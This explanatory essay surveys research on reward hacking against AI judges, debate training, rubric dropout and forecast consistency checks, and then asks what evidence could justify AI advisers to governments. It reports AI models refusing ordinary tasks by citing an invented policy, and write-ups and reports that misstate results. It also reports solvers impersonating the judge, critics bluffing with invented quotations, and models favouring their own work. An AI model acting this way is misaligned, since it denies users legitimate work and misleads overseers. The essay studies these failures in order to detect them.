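### Why the score can't show when to stop

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write an AI judge's score as the sum of true quality, the judge's bias and random noise. The developer sees only the sum. Suppose two training runs produce these results:

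| Training steps | Judge's score, both runs | True quality, run A | True quality, run B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 40 | 40 |
| 100 | 58 | 46 | 46 |
| 200 | 66 | 52 | 49 |
| 300 | 74 | 58 | 49 |
| 400 | 82 | 64 | 46 |
| 500 | 90 | 70 | 40 |

Run A should continue, while run B should have stopped by step 300. By step 500, run B has lost everything it gained, but its scores are identical to run A's.

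Developers normally detect overtraining by testing a model on questions it hasn't trained on. This test doesn't work when the model has learned to fool a judge, because the same tricks usually work on other questions. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics and found that its ability to convince a judge carried over to new problems better than its mathematical ability did. They suggest this is because a judge makes the same mistakes on many questions, whereas mathematical skills are more specific.

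Stopping training after a fixed number of steps doesn't work. Wang and colleagues planted known biases in a judge, such as a bonus for particular words or for answers that praised themselves. By comparing scores with and without the bonus, they could tell when a small model began to exploit it. Exploitation began between steps 68 and 478 in six of eight runs and never began in the other two.

The model began exploiting a bias sooner if the favoured feature already tended to appear in good answers. In the instruction-following runs, the researchers compared the feature's odds of appearing in good and bad answers during the first 60 steps. Exploitation began at step 116 when the odds were about equal (a ratio of 1.09), and at step 478 when they were about half as high in good answers (0.53). If confident memos are slightly better than hesitant ones at the start of training, a model may therefore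 learn early that its judge rewards confidence.

The gap in the model's own probabilities, described earlier, can show that the model has stopped learning to meet a rubric, but not that the rubric is wrong. Other checks need evidence beyond the training score.

### Asking a second judge

A developer can have a stronger judge grade the same answers as the training judge, but keep the stronger judge's grades out of training. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this in *Rubric Dropout* with models trained on medical and scientific rubrics. GPT-4o-mini supplied the training scores. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, graded the model's answers on a separate benchmark.

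In the main medical run, the scores from both judges, Claude and GPT-4o-mini, rose at first. Claude's peaked at 31% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. In the science run, Claude's score fell about 22 points from its peak by step 600. The researchers look for scores that move in opposite directions, which a constant difference in strictness can't explain. They ignore the size of the gap between the scores, because one judge may simply be stricter.

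Checking a model's scores against a second judge fails if the model learns tricks that work on both judges. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used gpt-oss-120b as the reference judge and trained smaller judges to imitate its scores. They then trained models to score highly with the smaller judges. When the smaller judge scored answers without reasoning first, the reference judge's scores eventually fell, which revealed the problem. When the smaller judge reasoned before scoring, scores from both judges kept rising.

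One of the models trained this way had learned to refuse its tasks. When a user asked for an essay about habits that lead to success, it refused, citing a made-up platform policy against writing text, and added a note approving the refusal. It used this strategy consistently across the 100 outputs that the researchers read. GPT-4.1, which judges a separate benchmark, preferred the refusing model's creative writing to a baseline model's about 90% of the time. Rewriting the reference judge's instructions to target this strategy didn't help.

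The smaller judges had learned from the reference judge's written reasoning. When the researchers skipped that step, the trained models fooled only the judge they had trained with. A reference judge is therefore a better check if it has little in common with the training judge. Both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 come from OpenAI, so this experiment doesn't show that a judge from another company would have been fooled. But in Zhou's experiment, training against one judge made wrong answers more convincing to judges from other companies too.

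Adding more judges helps less than it would if they were independent. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty graders, cites one in which nine leading AI judges provided only about as much information as two independent ones. By the earlier formula for correlated results, this corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.44.

Gupta and Joshi conclude that a grader's error rate matters less than whether the model can trigger the errors. If a grader accepts a share t of right answers and a share f of wrong ones, a right answer earns t − f more on average. Reversing 40% of a perfect grader's verdicts at random makes t 60% and f 40%, so right answers still earn 0.2 more. In one experiment with this much random error, a model reached 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% when all the verdicts were correct. In another experiment, the grader wrongly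 rewarded answers that contained the word "python", and accuracy ended at 0.6% instead of 85.6%. A developer who tests the grader on ordinary answers might miss such a trigger.

### Checking whether forecasts fit together

Developers can test forecasts for consistency without a judge or any outcomes. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, used ten logical rules, including that the probabilities of an event and its negation must sum to 1. They measured each violation by the improvement in log score that someone could guarantee by correcting the forecasts, whatever happened. For an event and its negation, with forecasts a and b, this is

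violation = −2 × ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

Suppose a model gives a ceasefire a 50% chance and no ceasefire a 60% chance. These add up to more than 100%, and the violation is about 0.01, the level at which the researchers count a test as failed. Changing the forecasts to 45% and 55% would improve their combined log score by about 0.01 whether or not the ceasefire happened.

Violations of some consistency rules, especially those about conditional probabilities, correlated above 0.9 with the models' Brier scores. Consistency can therefore help rank forecasters not trained for it, even on questions that won't resolve for years.

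The ten consistency rules are easy to game, however. Always answering 50% satisfies the rule about negation and six of the others. It fails the rule that the chance of two events both happening equals the chance of the first times the chance of the second given the first, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. A forecaster can satisfy all ten rules by imagining one future and giving 100% to everything that happens in it and 0% to everything else.

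Paleka and colleagues also built a forecaster that adjusted its answers to satisfy chosen consistency rules. It became more consistent on those rules but not on others, and its accuracy didn't improve. This is causal Goodhart, because consistency tends to accompany good forecasting but doesn't cause it. By contrast, *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites evidence that training on real outcomes makes forecasts more consistent without rewarding consistency.

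Simple consistency tests also no longer separate the best models. In the Prophet Arena study, Yang and colleagues found that most models did very well on two basic tests, which checked, for example, that a model gave a higher chance to bitcoin exceeding $200,000 than to its exceeding $220,000. Harder tests still reveal differences. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) tested 15 models on stock-market forecasts and found that they differed more in consistency than in accuracy. Forecasts with richer logical relationships were less consistent, even from models that did well on simpler ones.

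A contradiction can help a forecaster find a mistake. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) describes a method that revisits the forecaster's reasoning when two forecasts conflict, instead of only adjusting the numbers. The method improved both consistency and accuracy. But no consistency test can detect an error that all the related forecasts share. *Probability Contracts* (2026) measures shared errors separately from disagreements, using artificial problems whose exact probabilities are known.

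### Known answers, later events and expert readers

A developer can mix in questions with known answers and keep those answers out of the training reward. If accuracy on these questions falls while the judge's score rises, the developer knows something has gone wrong, even if every judge has been fooled. However, reliably detecting a fall from 65% to 60% takes about 1,470 questions in each of two separate tests, by the formula used earlier for comparing two strategies.

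The hidden questions also have to resemble the ones that matter. A model could keep answering questions about last month's news correctly while its advice about the next decade gets worse. It could also learn to recognise the test questions, much as the later versions of o3 in Højmark and colleagues' study adapted to what they predicted their grader would reward.

Correcting the training takes more true answers than detecting a problem does. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers alternated a flawed grader with a perfect one. Using the perfect grader every ten steps made a permanent stall temporary, but preventing a complete collapse required using it every two steps. Even then, the model kept exploiting the flawed grader's weakness. In another study, models trained on their own majority answers, and researchers supplied the correct answers to 20% of the problems. This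 prevented collapse when the researchers chose those problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random.

When a model forecasts real events, a developer can wait to see what happens. Paleka and colleagues' benchmark contains 3,000 consistency checks on forecasts that resolve in 2028, so researchers can measure consistency now and accuracy later. A developer could save forecasts from every stage of training and later find out which stage was most accurate. But the answer would come too late for that model, and the next run might be most accurate at a different stage. If one unusual event decided many of the questions, the stage that scored best might also just have been lucky. Hindsight simulation shortens the wait when evaluating advice, but the developer then has to rely on the simulator.

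Expert readers can find problems that don't show up in any score, as Liu and colleagues did by reading 100 outputs. Researchers can automate some of this work. Wang and colleagues built an AI agent that reads training logs for signs of exploitation. According to Gupta and Joshi, it flagged all six runs in which the model exploited a planted bias. But those biases favoured conspicuous features such as self-praise, and a plausible but baseless prediction in a strategy memo would be harder to spot. Experts may also be misled, since RLHF made people more likely to accept wrong answers in Wen and colleagues' study. Audits also help only if the developer acts on them, which OpenAI didn't do before releasing the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

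### Training with a critic

Debate training tries to prevent the failures that these checks find. One copy of the model proposes an answer, and another criticises it before the judge decides.

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test of this on mathematics problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult school competition. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash and kept the judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, unchanged, to imitate a future in which an older, weaker model supervises a newer one. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems itself. The model being trained started slightly below this level but soon passed it.

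The judge voted eight times on whether each solution's final answer was correct. If six votes accepted the answer, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The critic's reward therefore rose with each vote to reject, even when the solution was correct. The same model played solver and critic and was trained on both roles. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results, except in a comparison run that trained on them directly.

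| Source of the reward | Best accuracy on new problems | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Accuracy falls |
| Judge after hearing a critic | 74.7% | Accuracy holds steady |
| Correct answers | 77.3% | Accuracy levels off |

The critic recovered (74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6), or about 45%, of the advantage of training on correct answers. The gain is only two percentage points, and the last row comes from a single run. But the comparison favors the judge alone, because finding its best stopping point required the correct answers. A developer without them would probably stop training too early or too late. The exact stopping point matters less with a critic, because accuracy doesn't soon collapse.

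Kenton and colleagues also measured the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. A value of 1 means perfect verdicts, and 0 means the judge accepts right and wrong answers equally often. Without a critic, this correlation fell steadily while the reward rose. The solver learned to insert comments impersonating the judge or the critic, and almost all its solutions contained them by 60% of the way through training. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the correlation stayed stable for much longer and the impersonation didn't appear.

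### Stopping the critic from exploiting the judge

The critic can also learn to manipulate the judge. In early tests the judge favoured length, and the critic's objections grew longer until it won on almost every problem. The researchers set limits of 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised the critic for exceeding them. All three limits gave similar accuracy, although at 150 words the critic used bold text and emphatic language and occasionally dominated. The researchers think that without such restrictions a critic will exploit the judge by default. But a short limit can stop the critic from explaining a subtle mistake.

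Telling the critic to be honest made no lasting difference. One set of instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, which it often did early in training but rarely by the end, because the reward favoured objecting.

In another test, the researchers weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The critic then often bluffed, inventing quotations or claiming that the solver had misread the problem. Letting the solver reply to the critic raised accuracy almost to the level the normal judge reached when the solver could not reply. It did not make the debate more honest, though, since the solver's replies also used capital letters and accusations.

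In another experiment, a critic rewarded only for leading the judge to the correct verdict learned slowly, even though a critic trained to classify the solutions directly learned to tell right from wrong reasonably well. Being able to recognize the right answer was therefore not enough for a critic to persuade this judge of it.

Simpler methods did worse than the judge alone. Asking the judge to choose between two solutions sped up exploitation. Requiring short, numbered steps lowered peak accuracy and made the decline steeper.

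### What other debate experiments found

In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics, with a weaker judge, Llama 3.1 8B, but got a partly contrary result. The solver became more accurate, but the judge became less reliable and rejected correct solutions increasingly often. The critic had learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotional language. In the longer version of the debate, it first agreed with the solver, then denounced the solution in its final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

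The solver could still improve because training depends on the difference between the rewards for right and wrong answers. If a judge accepts 30% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, right answers receive 0.25 more reward on average. But someone who relied on that judge's verdicts would reject most of the right answers. A ministry that used a debate to decide which advice to follow would have this problem, even if the training had produced a better adviser.

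Wells and colleagues blame the rules, which always rewarded the critic for a rejection and gave it the last word. The main version of Kenton and colleagues' debate had the same features, so those rules can't fully explain the difference. Kenton and colleagues point out that Wells and colleagues' model could already solve most of its problems, and they think this led Wells and colleagues to restrict its reasoning. Kenton and colleagues' own limit on the critic's words may also have mattered. Wells and colleagues' main results come from one set of runs, so chance may explain some of the difference.

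*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested how a critic affects the judge, without training either, using five pairs of models on programming and logic puzzles. With three pairs, the critic raised the judge's score for telling right answers from wrong ones by 7 to 16 points, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. With the other two pairs, the critic made no difference.

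The critic helped only if it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of repeating them. One critique gave almost all of the benefit, and further rounds added nothing measurable. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. A commenter on the follow-up post *When does debate help a weak judge?* notes that a critic from the judge's own model family might miss the same mistakes.

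It is also unclear whether the critic has to be trained or can stay fixed. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of n optimization* reports experiments that selected the best of several answers instead of training a model. On programming problems, selecting with the judge alone made the chosen solutions less accurate, and adding a critic removed this effect. Selecting the critic's best objections as well made almost no further difference. In early tests by Kenton and colleagues, however, debates with a fixed critic did no better than the judge alone. Training applies more optimization pressure than choosing among ten answers, so a fixed critic may be enough at first and fail later.

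### Removing parts of the rubric at random

*Rubric Dropout* proposes a less resource-intensive way to limit exploitation, which is to ignore a random 30–50% of the rubric's criteria at each training step. This is meant to keep a model from relying on a trick that satisfies one criterion, since that criterion often won't count. All answers to the same question are still scored on the same criteria, so their scores remain comparable.

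Suppose one memo beats the average by 4 points on a single criterion, and another beats it by 1 point on each of four criteria. If every criterion has an independent 50% chance of counting, both memos lead by 2 points on average. But the first memo's lead typically varies by 2 points and the second's by only 1, so training gets a noisier signal in favour of the first. Yang and colleagues present this as an intuition for why the method works, not as a proven explanation.

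The table gives the stronger judge's average scores between steps 400 and 600 for the largest model tested, which had 8 billion parameters.

| Share of criteria removed | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 29.2% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 30.1% | 57.4% |

Dropout mainly slowed the decline in scores, since the best scores during training were about the same with and without it. In science, the stronger judge's score still fell 16 points from its peak with half the criteria removed, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. Developers would still need to know when to stop training, though stopping too late would lower the score less.

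Dropout works less well if several criteria reward the same thing. If two criteria both reward clear organisation, removing each criterion independently with a 50% chance leaves at least one of them in place 75% of the time. Removing similar criteria together lowers this to 50%, and doing so further improved the stronger judge's scores. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the answers gave worse results than the ordinary rubric.

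Removing criteria from a rubric, in any pattern, cannot add one that is missing. If no criterion penalises baseless predictions, a model can make one at every step without losing points.

### Whether results from mathematics carry over to advice

A judge can usually settle a mathematical objection. If the critic claims the solver added two numbers incorrectly, the judge can repeat the sum. Kenton and colleagues' judge could solve two-thirds of the problems by itself. A judge can also check some objections to a strategy memo, such as a claim that it misquotes a trade figure or overlooks an existing treaty. But if the critic says sanctions will make a government more defiant, and the adviser says they will make it negotiate, the judge can only decide which argument sounds better.

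Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helped only when the judge checked its claims, so debate may train two persuasive models instead of one on the parts of a memo that nobody can check. Arcadia Alignment worries that models will become compelling faster than they become accurate on hard-to-verify questions. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that judges may find persuasive or sycophantic arguments harder to resist where there is no objective answer, and they call transfer to such tasks the most critical open question.

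A critic could also teach the adviser to be vague. The adviser might learn that "pressure should be calibrated to circumstances" attracts fewer objections than a specific recommendation. A solver can't avoid criticism this way in mathematics, because the problem requires a final answer. A developer could require a probability or a decision in every memo, but the critic and judge would still have no way to show that 60% was better than 40%.

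The evidence for most other remedies is similarly narrow. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical. The tasks in the rubric experiments are closer to giving advice, but AI judges also measured the experiments' success.

Developers could train a model through debate on questions about future events, without using the outcomes, and score its forecasts once the outcomes are known. Wells and colleagues mention forecasting questions as a possible test of this kind. The judge would be uncertain during training, as it would be with advice, but researchers would eventually learn whether the debates had made the forecasts more accurate or only more convincing.

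## What counts as evidence that AI can help governments coordinate

Some researchers who worry about advanced AI also want to use AI to manage the danger. During the transition to advanced AI, governments may need to agree on limits, check that rivals respect them and make decisions about unprecedented technology. Several plans involve using AI to help with this work, but the skills the AI would need differ from plan to plan.

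### The plans and what they assume

*AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, makes the fullest case for speeding up the development of helpful AI tools instead of waiting for the market to supply them. Its main reason is that when AI advances quickly, even a few months could decide whether a protective tool arrives before the danger it addresses. Forethought suggests that around 30% of people working on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, should already focus on this.

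The table lists four of the tools. Forethought states some of the assumptions in the last column, and the others follow from the task.

| Tool | How it would help | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Rivals who trust the same forecasts can agree on what to expect | A strong general track record that both sides accept |
| Negotiation | The AI searches many possible deals and keeps each side's secrets | Accurate predictions of what each side would accept and keep |
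| Treaty verification | An AI inspector finds violations without leaking secrets | Reliable detection, even when someone tries to fool the inspector |
| Treaty enforcement | The AI acts when a party breaks the terms | Sound behaviour in situations that have never occurred |

Verification is the easiest of the four to test. A tester can hide a mock violation in a data centre's records and see whether the AI finds it, so the right answer is known, much as it is in coding tasks. Forecasts can also be checked against a right answer, but only after a delay. Existing track records mostly cover forecasts made weeks or months ahead, and skill at that range doesn't guarantee skill over longer periods.

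Negotiation is harder to test. Forethought imagines an AI that explores many possible agreements and examines what different coalitions might think of each. This could turn up a good deal that tired diplomats would miss. But the search also optimizes hard against the AI's predictions of what people will accept, so the agreement it selects may have faults that the AI failed to predict. Secrecy makes testing harder still, because if neither government may see what the other told the mediator, neither can check whether the mediator described the other side's position honestly.

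Forethought warns that coordination tools could help small cliques seize and keep power. Tools for making binding commitments could start a race to extort opponents with credible threats, or lock humanity into choices before it is wise enough to make them. These dangers mostly come from tools that work, but one of Forethought's recommendations could contribute to a separate problem, tools that only appear to work. Forethought wants more benchmarks for skills such as negotiation, partly because developers treat benchmarks as targets. This speeds up progress if the benchmark is good, which is why Forethought asks for robust ones, but a benchmark that scored only the agreement rate would lead developers to improve the wrong skill.

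A 2024 essay competition produced further proposals. Cotton-Barratt announced it in *Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy* and argued that people make better choices when they have deep and wise advice, and that advanced AI will create many new situations in which they need it. AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy* summarises the 14 prize-winning entries and gives the judges' criticisms.

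The entry closest to government is by Ashwin Acharya and Michaelah Gertz-Billingsley. They observe that governments have been slow to adopt advanced AI, partly because officials doubt its reliability. They ask what a good AI adviser to government would look like if developers gradually fixed the main faults, including made-up facts, systematic bias and misleading accounts of the AI's own reasoning. They want it to answer the questions officials should have asked as well as those they did. Organisations that advise governments, such as RAND, would start with systems that summarise experts' views. Later systems would guide the experts' discussion, and eventually AI would largely replace that discussion.

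Mistakes become harder to catch at each of these stages. An expert can complain about a bad summary of their own view, but once AI systems supply most of the discussion, there may be no independent opinion to check that discussion against. The essay's opening supposition is itself in dispute, because training on graders' scores can hide faults instead of fixing them.

Oscar Delaney's entry argues against building "wise" AI. Delaney takes wisdom to mean intuition that is easy to state but hard to justify, so others have to accept it on faith. Delaney would prefer early advanced systems to reason carefully in ways people can check. David Manley, a philosopher and one of the judges, also questions whether people should trust apparently deep insights without transparent reasoning. Checkable reasoning would help an official find a false trade figure, but it would help less with a prediction about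 a rival's response, because convincing explanations are only weakly related to accurate forecasts.

In the entry *An Overview of “Obvious” Approaches to Training Wise AI Advisors*, Chris Leong favours training models to imitate people the developer considers wise, ideally with no reinforcement learning. This would avoid training a model to exploit a grader's mistakes. However, the developer still has to choose whom to imitate, and choosing famous advisers could pass on the overconfidence that Tetlock found among them.

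### Trusting an adviser that has passed only easy tests

A ministry might adopt an AI adviser because it scores highest on benchmarks, officials like it and negotiators accept its drafts in a trial. All three are proxies, based mostly on routine cases. The ministry then hires fewer analysts, and the remaining staff get out of practice. If the AI fails in a crisis, the ministry has no good alternative.

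Suppose 1% of a ministry's cases are crises, and advice turns out to be sound at these rates:

| Adviser | Routine cases | Crises | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials | 90% | 70% | 90% |
| AI | 95% | 40% | 94% |

The AI makes fewer mistakes overall, but a trial with 200 cases would include only two crises on average, and about 13% of such trials would include none. In 10,000 cases, the AI would prevent 495 routine mistakes and cause 30 additional mistakes in crises. Replacing the officials would therefore do net harm if a mistake in a crisis is more than 16.5 times as harmful as a routine one, and for a foreign ministry it could easily be thousands of times as harmful.

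A record of crises without a failure is also weaker evidence than it seems. An adviser that fails in 1% of crises has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 of them without failing, since 0.99^300 ≈ 0.05. As a rule of thumb, n independent cases without a failure give 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Thirty successes in a row are therefore compatible with a failure rate of nearly 10%, and few governments face even thirty comparable crises in a generation.

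### Refusing help that nobody can prove

Too much caution can also do harm, by the same arithmetic. Suppose officials give sound advice in 60% of crises and the AI would do so in 70%. If both advised on every crisis and their mistakes were unrelated, then by the earlier formula for comparing two strategies, it would take about 350 crises to show the difference reliably. A ministry with ten crises a year would wait 35 years for that evidence and make about 35 avoidable mistakes in the meantime.

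Nobody holds human advisers to that standard. As Shulman argued, an AI could be quite inaccurate and still improve on what a government has now.

Officials also tend to escape blame for refusing an AI's advice, because people may never learn that the advice was good, even if it would have prevented a war. If a minister follows the advice and a negotiation collapses, everyone can see the result and many will blame the AI. Outcome bias therefore gives officials a reason to be too cautious about using AI, even when it would help on average.

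How much evidence a ministry should want depends on what it plans to do with the adviser. Let p be the chance that the adviser really is better than the alternative, G the gain from using it if it is, and L the loss if it isn't. Using the adviser is worthwhile on average when p × G is greater than (1 − p) × L, which means

p > L / (G + L)

Suppose an AI writes a second opinion that officials read after forming their own view. If a good second opinion gains 10 and a bad one loses 2, a ministry needs to be only about 17% confident that the opinion will be good. If an AI instead enforces a treaty without human approval, the gain might be 50 when it is right and the loss 450 when it is wrong, so the required confidence is 90%. A government that applies one standard to both uses may automate enforcement after a trial that justifies only a second opinion, or refuse second opinions because it doubts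 that AI can enforce treaties.

The formula treats p as fixed, but p can rise with use, because a ministry that asks for second opinions and keeps them will later have a record to examine. But officials may also start to defer to the second opinion, which would raise L even though no one decided to rely on it more.

### Epoch's test on its own work

Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, has tested whether benchmark scores predict how well models do the work of a particular office. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the first round in *The Epoch Brief*. Researchers gave six models 11 tasks drawn from Epoch's own work, covering graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and the design of research projects. Each model had a workspace, a Google account and about the same information as a new employee. It got one attempt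 at each task and no human help.

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee's work. The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than on open-ended ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on the length of the tested models' output that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A minister who received a report like this might base a policy on a mistake in the experiment.

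Hong (2026) reported the next round, which included newer models, on 17 November in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly level at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, but when experts graded their work by hand, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

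Two models can tie on a benchmark index and still differ widely on the work a government needs done, so a ministry choosing between them should try both on its own past cases. The size of the difference is less certain. If the gap between two models' scores typically varies by about 25 points from task to task, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 7.5 points over 11 tasks. Another office's tasks might also favour the other model.

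The study provides little evidence about whether either model would give good advice in a crisis. Designing a chart and planning an experiment are different from predicting how a government will respond to sanctions. Epoch's experts could also see most of what made the work good or bad, while an official reading a ten-year forecast can't. Hand-grading is still a proxy, and it works best when the grader knows the job well.

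The low scores also don't show that the models are useless as assistants. The models worked without human help, whereas a ministry could have an official check and correct each draft. Hong and colleagues note that work which fails the standard can still be helpful, although someone has to find and fix every mistake. Epoch has partly automated one task, making basic charts, because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable one on the first attempt. It did so after testing AI on that specific task, and it kept people on the others.

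Models in the November round also preferred their own output to better human work. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which greater capability didn't reduce this preference and could increase it. A ministry therefore shouldn't ask an AI adviser whether its own memo is better than an official's. It also shouldn't rely on the AI's account of a trial. Owen and Bye's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) describes another of Epoch's tests, in which models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one. Their best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain, but their write-ups overstated the results.

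### Four kinds of evidence and how long they take

A planner who wants more than benchmark scores could ask for track records, blind comparisons, follow-up on agreements or tests by opponents. The times below are rough estimates based on the sample sizes explained after the table.

| Evidence | Time needed | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Track record on two-week questions | About six months | Errors that appear only at long range |
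| Track record on ten-year questions | More than ten years | Whether newer models share the skill |
| Blind comparison with human advisers | About five months | Faults that readers can't see |
| Follow-up of small private disputes | Four to eight months after each agreement | How the mediator would handle governments |
| Follow-up of peace agreements | Five years or more | What would have happened without the mediator |
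| Tests by opponents | A few weeks | Attacks that nobody tried |

**Track records.** If two forecasters' Brier scores on a question typically differ by 0.15, it takes about 440 questions to detect an average difference of 0.02 reliably. A ministry that asks 20 questions a week would need 22 weeks to ask that many, and would then have to wait for the last ones to resolve. It should report results separately for each resolution horizon, because an overall average would mostly reflect short-range questions. It should also repeat the test in other periods, as Paleka and colleagues recommend.

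Another problem with long records is that models change faster than the events resolve. Epoch graded Claude Fable 5.1 in October and Claude Fable 5.2 in November. By the time a model has a ten-year record, its developer will have replaced it many times. A planner could instead track how well successive models from the same developer or training method do, but this assumes the next model will resemble the earlier ones in the ways that matter.

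In a blind comparison, officials and the AI answer the same questions, and experienced readers choose the better answer without knowing who wrote it. About 194 pairs are enough to distinguish a 60% preference for one side from an even split. Collecting them takes roughly 19 weeks at ten pairs a week. Someone should first edit the answers to a similar length and style, because readers tend to prefer longer answers and may recognise an AI's writing.

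Few ministries would replace all their advisers with an AI, so it is more useful to compare officials who have the AI's help with officials who don't, assigning cases at random. Officials should also record their own forecast before they see the AI's. The ministry can then check later whether the AI improved their judgment or only changed it, which a user satisfaction survey can't show.

**Follow-up of agreements.** A developer could follow up on small disputes four to eight months after an AI mediated them, as researchers did in Buffalo. For peace agreements, detecting even a large difference in durability would take far longer, about five years by the earlier estimate. A government deciding in the next few years whether to use an AI mediator could not collect that evidence in time, so it would have to look at signs such as whether each side would have signed without pressure.

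**Tests by opponents.** A ministry can pay a team to make the adviser fail. The team might slip a forged intelligence report into the adviser's sources, bluff in a practice negotiation, or invent a crisis in which the usual pattern breaks. This works best for rare failures, because the team searches for them. It can expose a serious weakness in an afternoon. Finding no failure is weaker evidence than finding one, and the rule of 3/n doesn't apply, because the attacks aren't a random sample of the situations the adviser will meet.

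A foreign government would run such tests too. If it has access to the same model, it can rehearse a negotiation thousands of times and learn which messages make the model recommend concessions. So the ministry's own team should have at least as much access and time as a rival would, and should repeat the tests with each new version of the model.

Of these methods, only opponents' tests are likely to produce results within weeks, and only long track records and follow-up measure the distant outcomes governments care about most. Forethought's plans concern a period in which a few months may matter, so many decisions will be made before the best evidence is available. Ministries can still prepare for later decisions by saving dated forecasts and recommendations now, along with the model version and what officials believed beforehand, because nobody can reconstruct such a record honestly once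 the outcomes are known.
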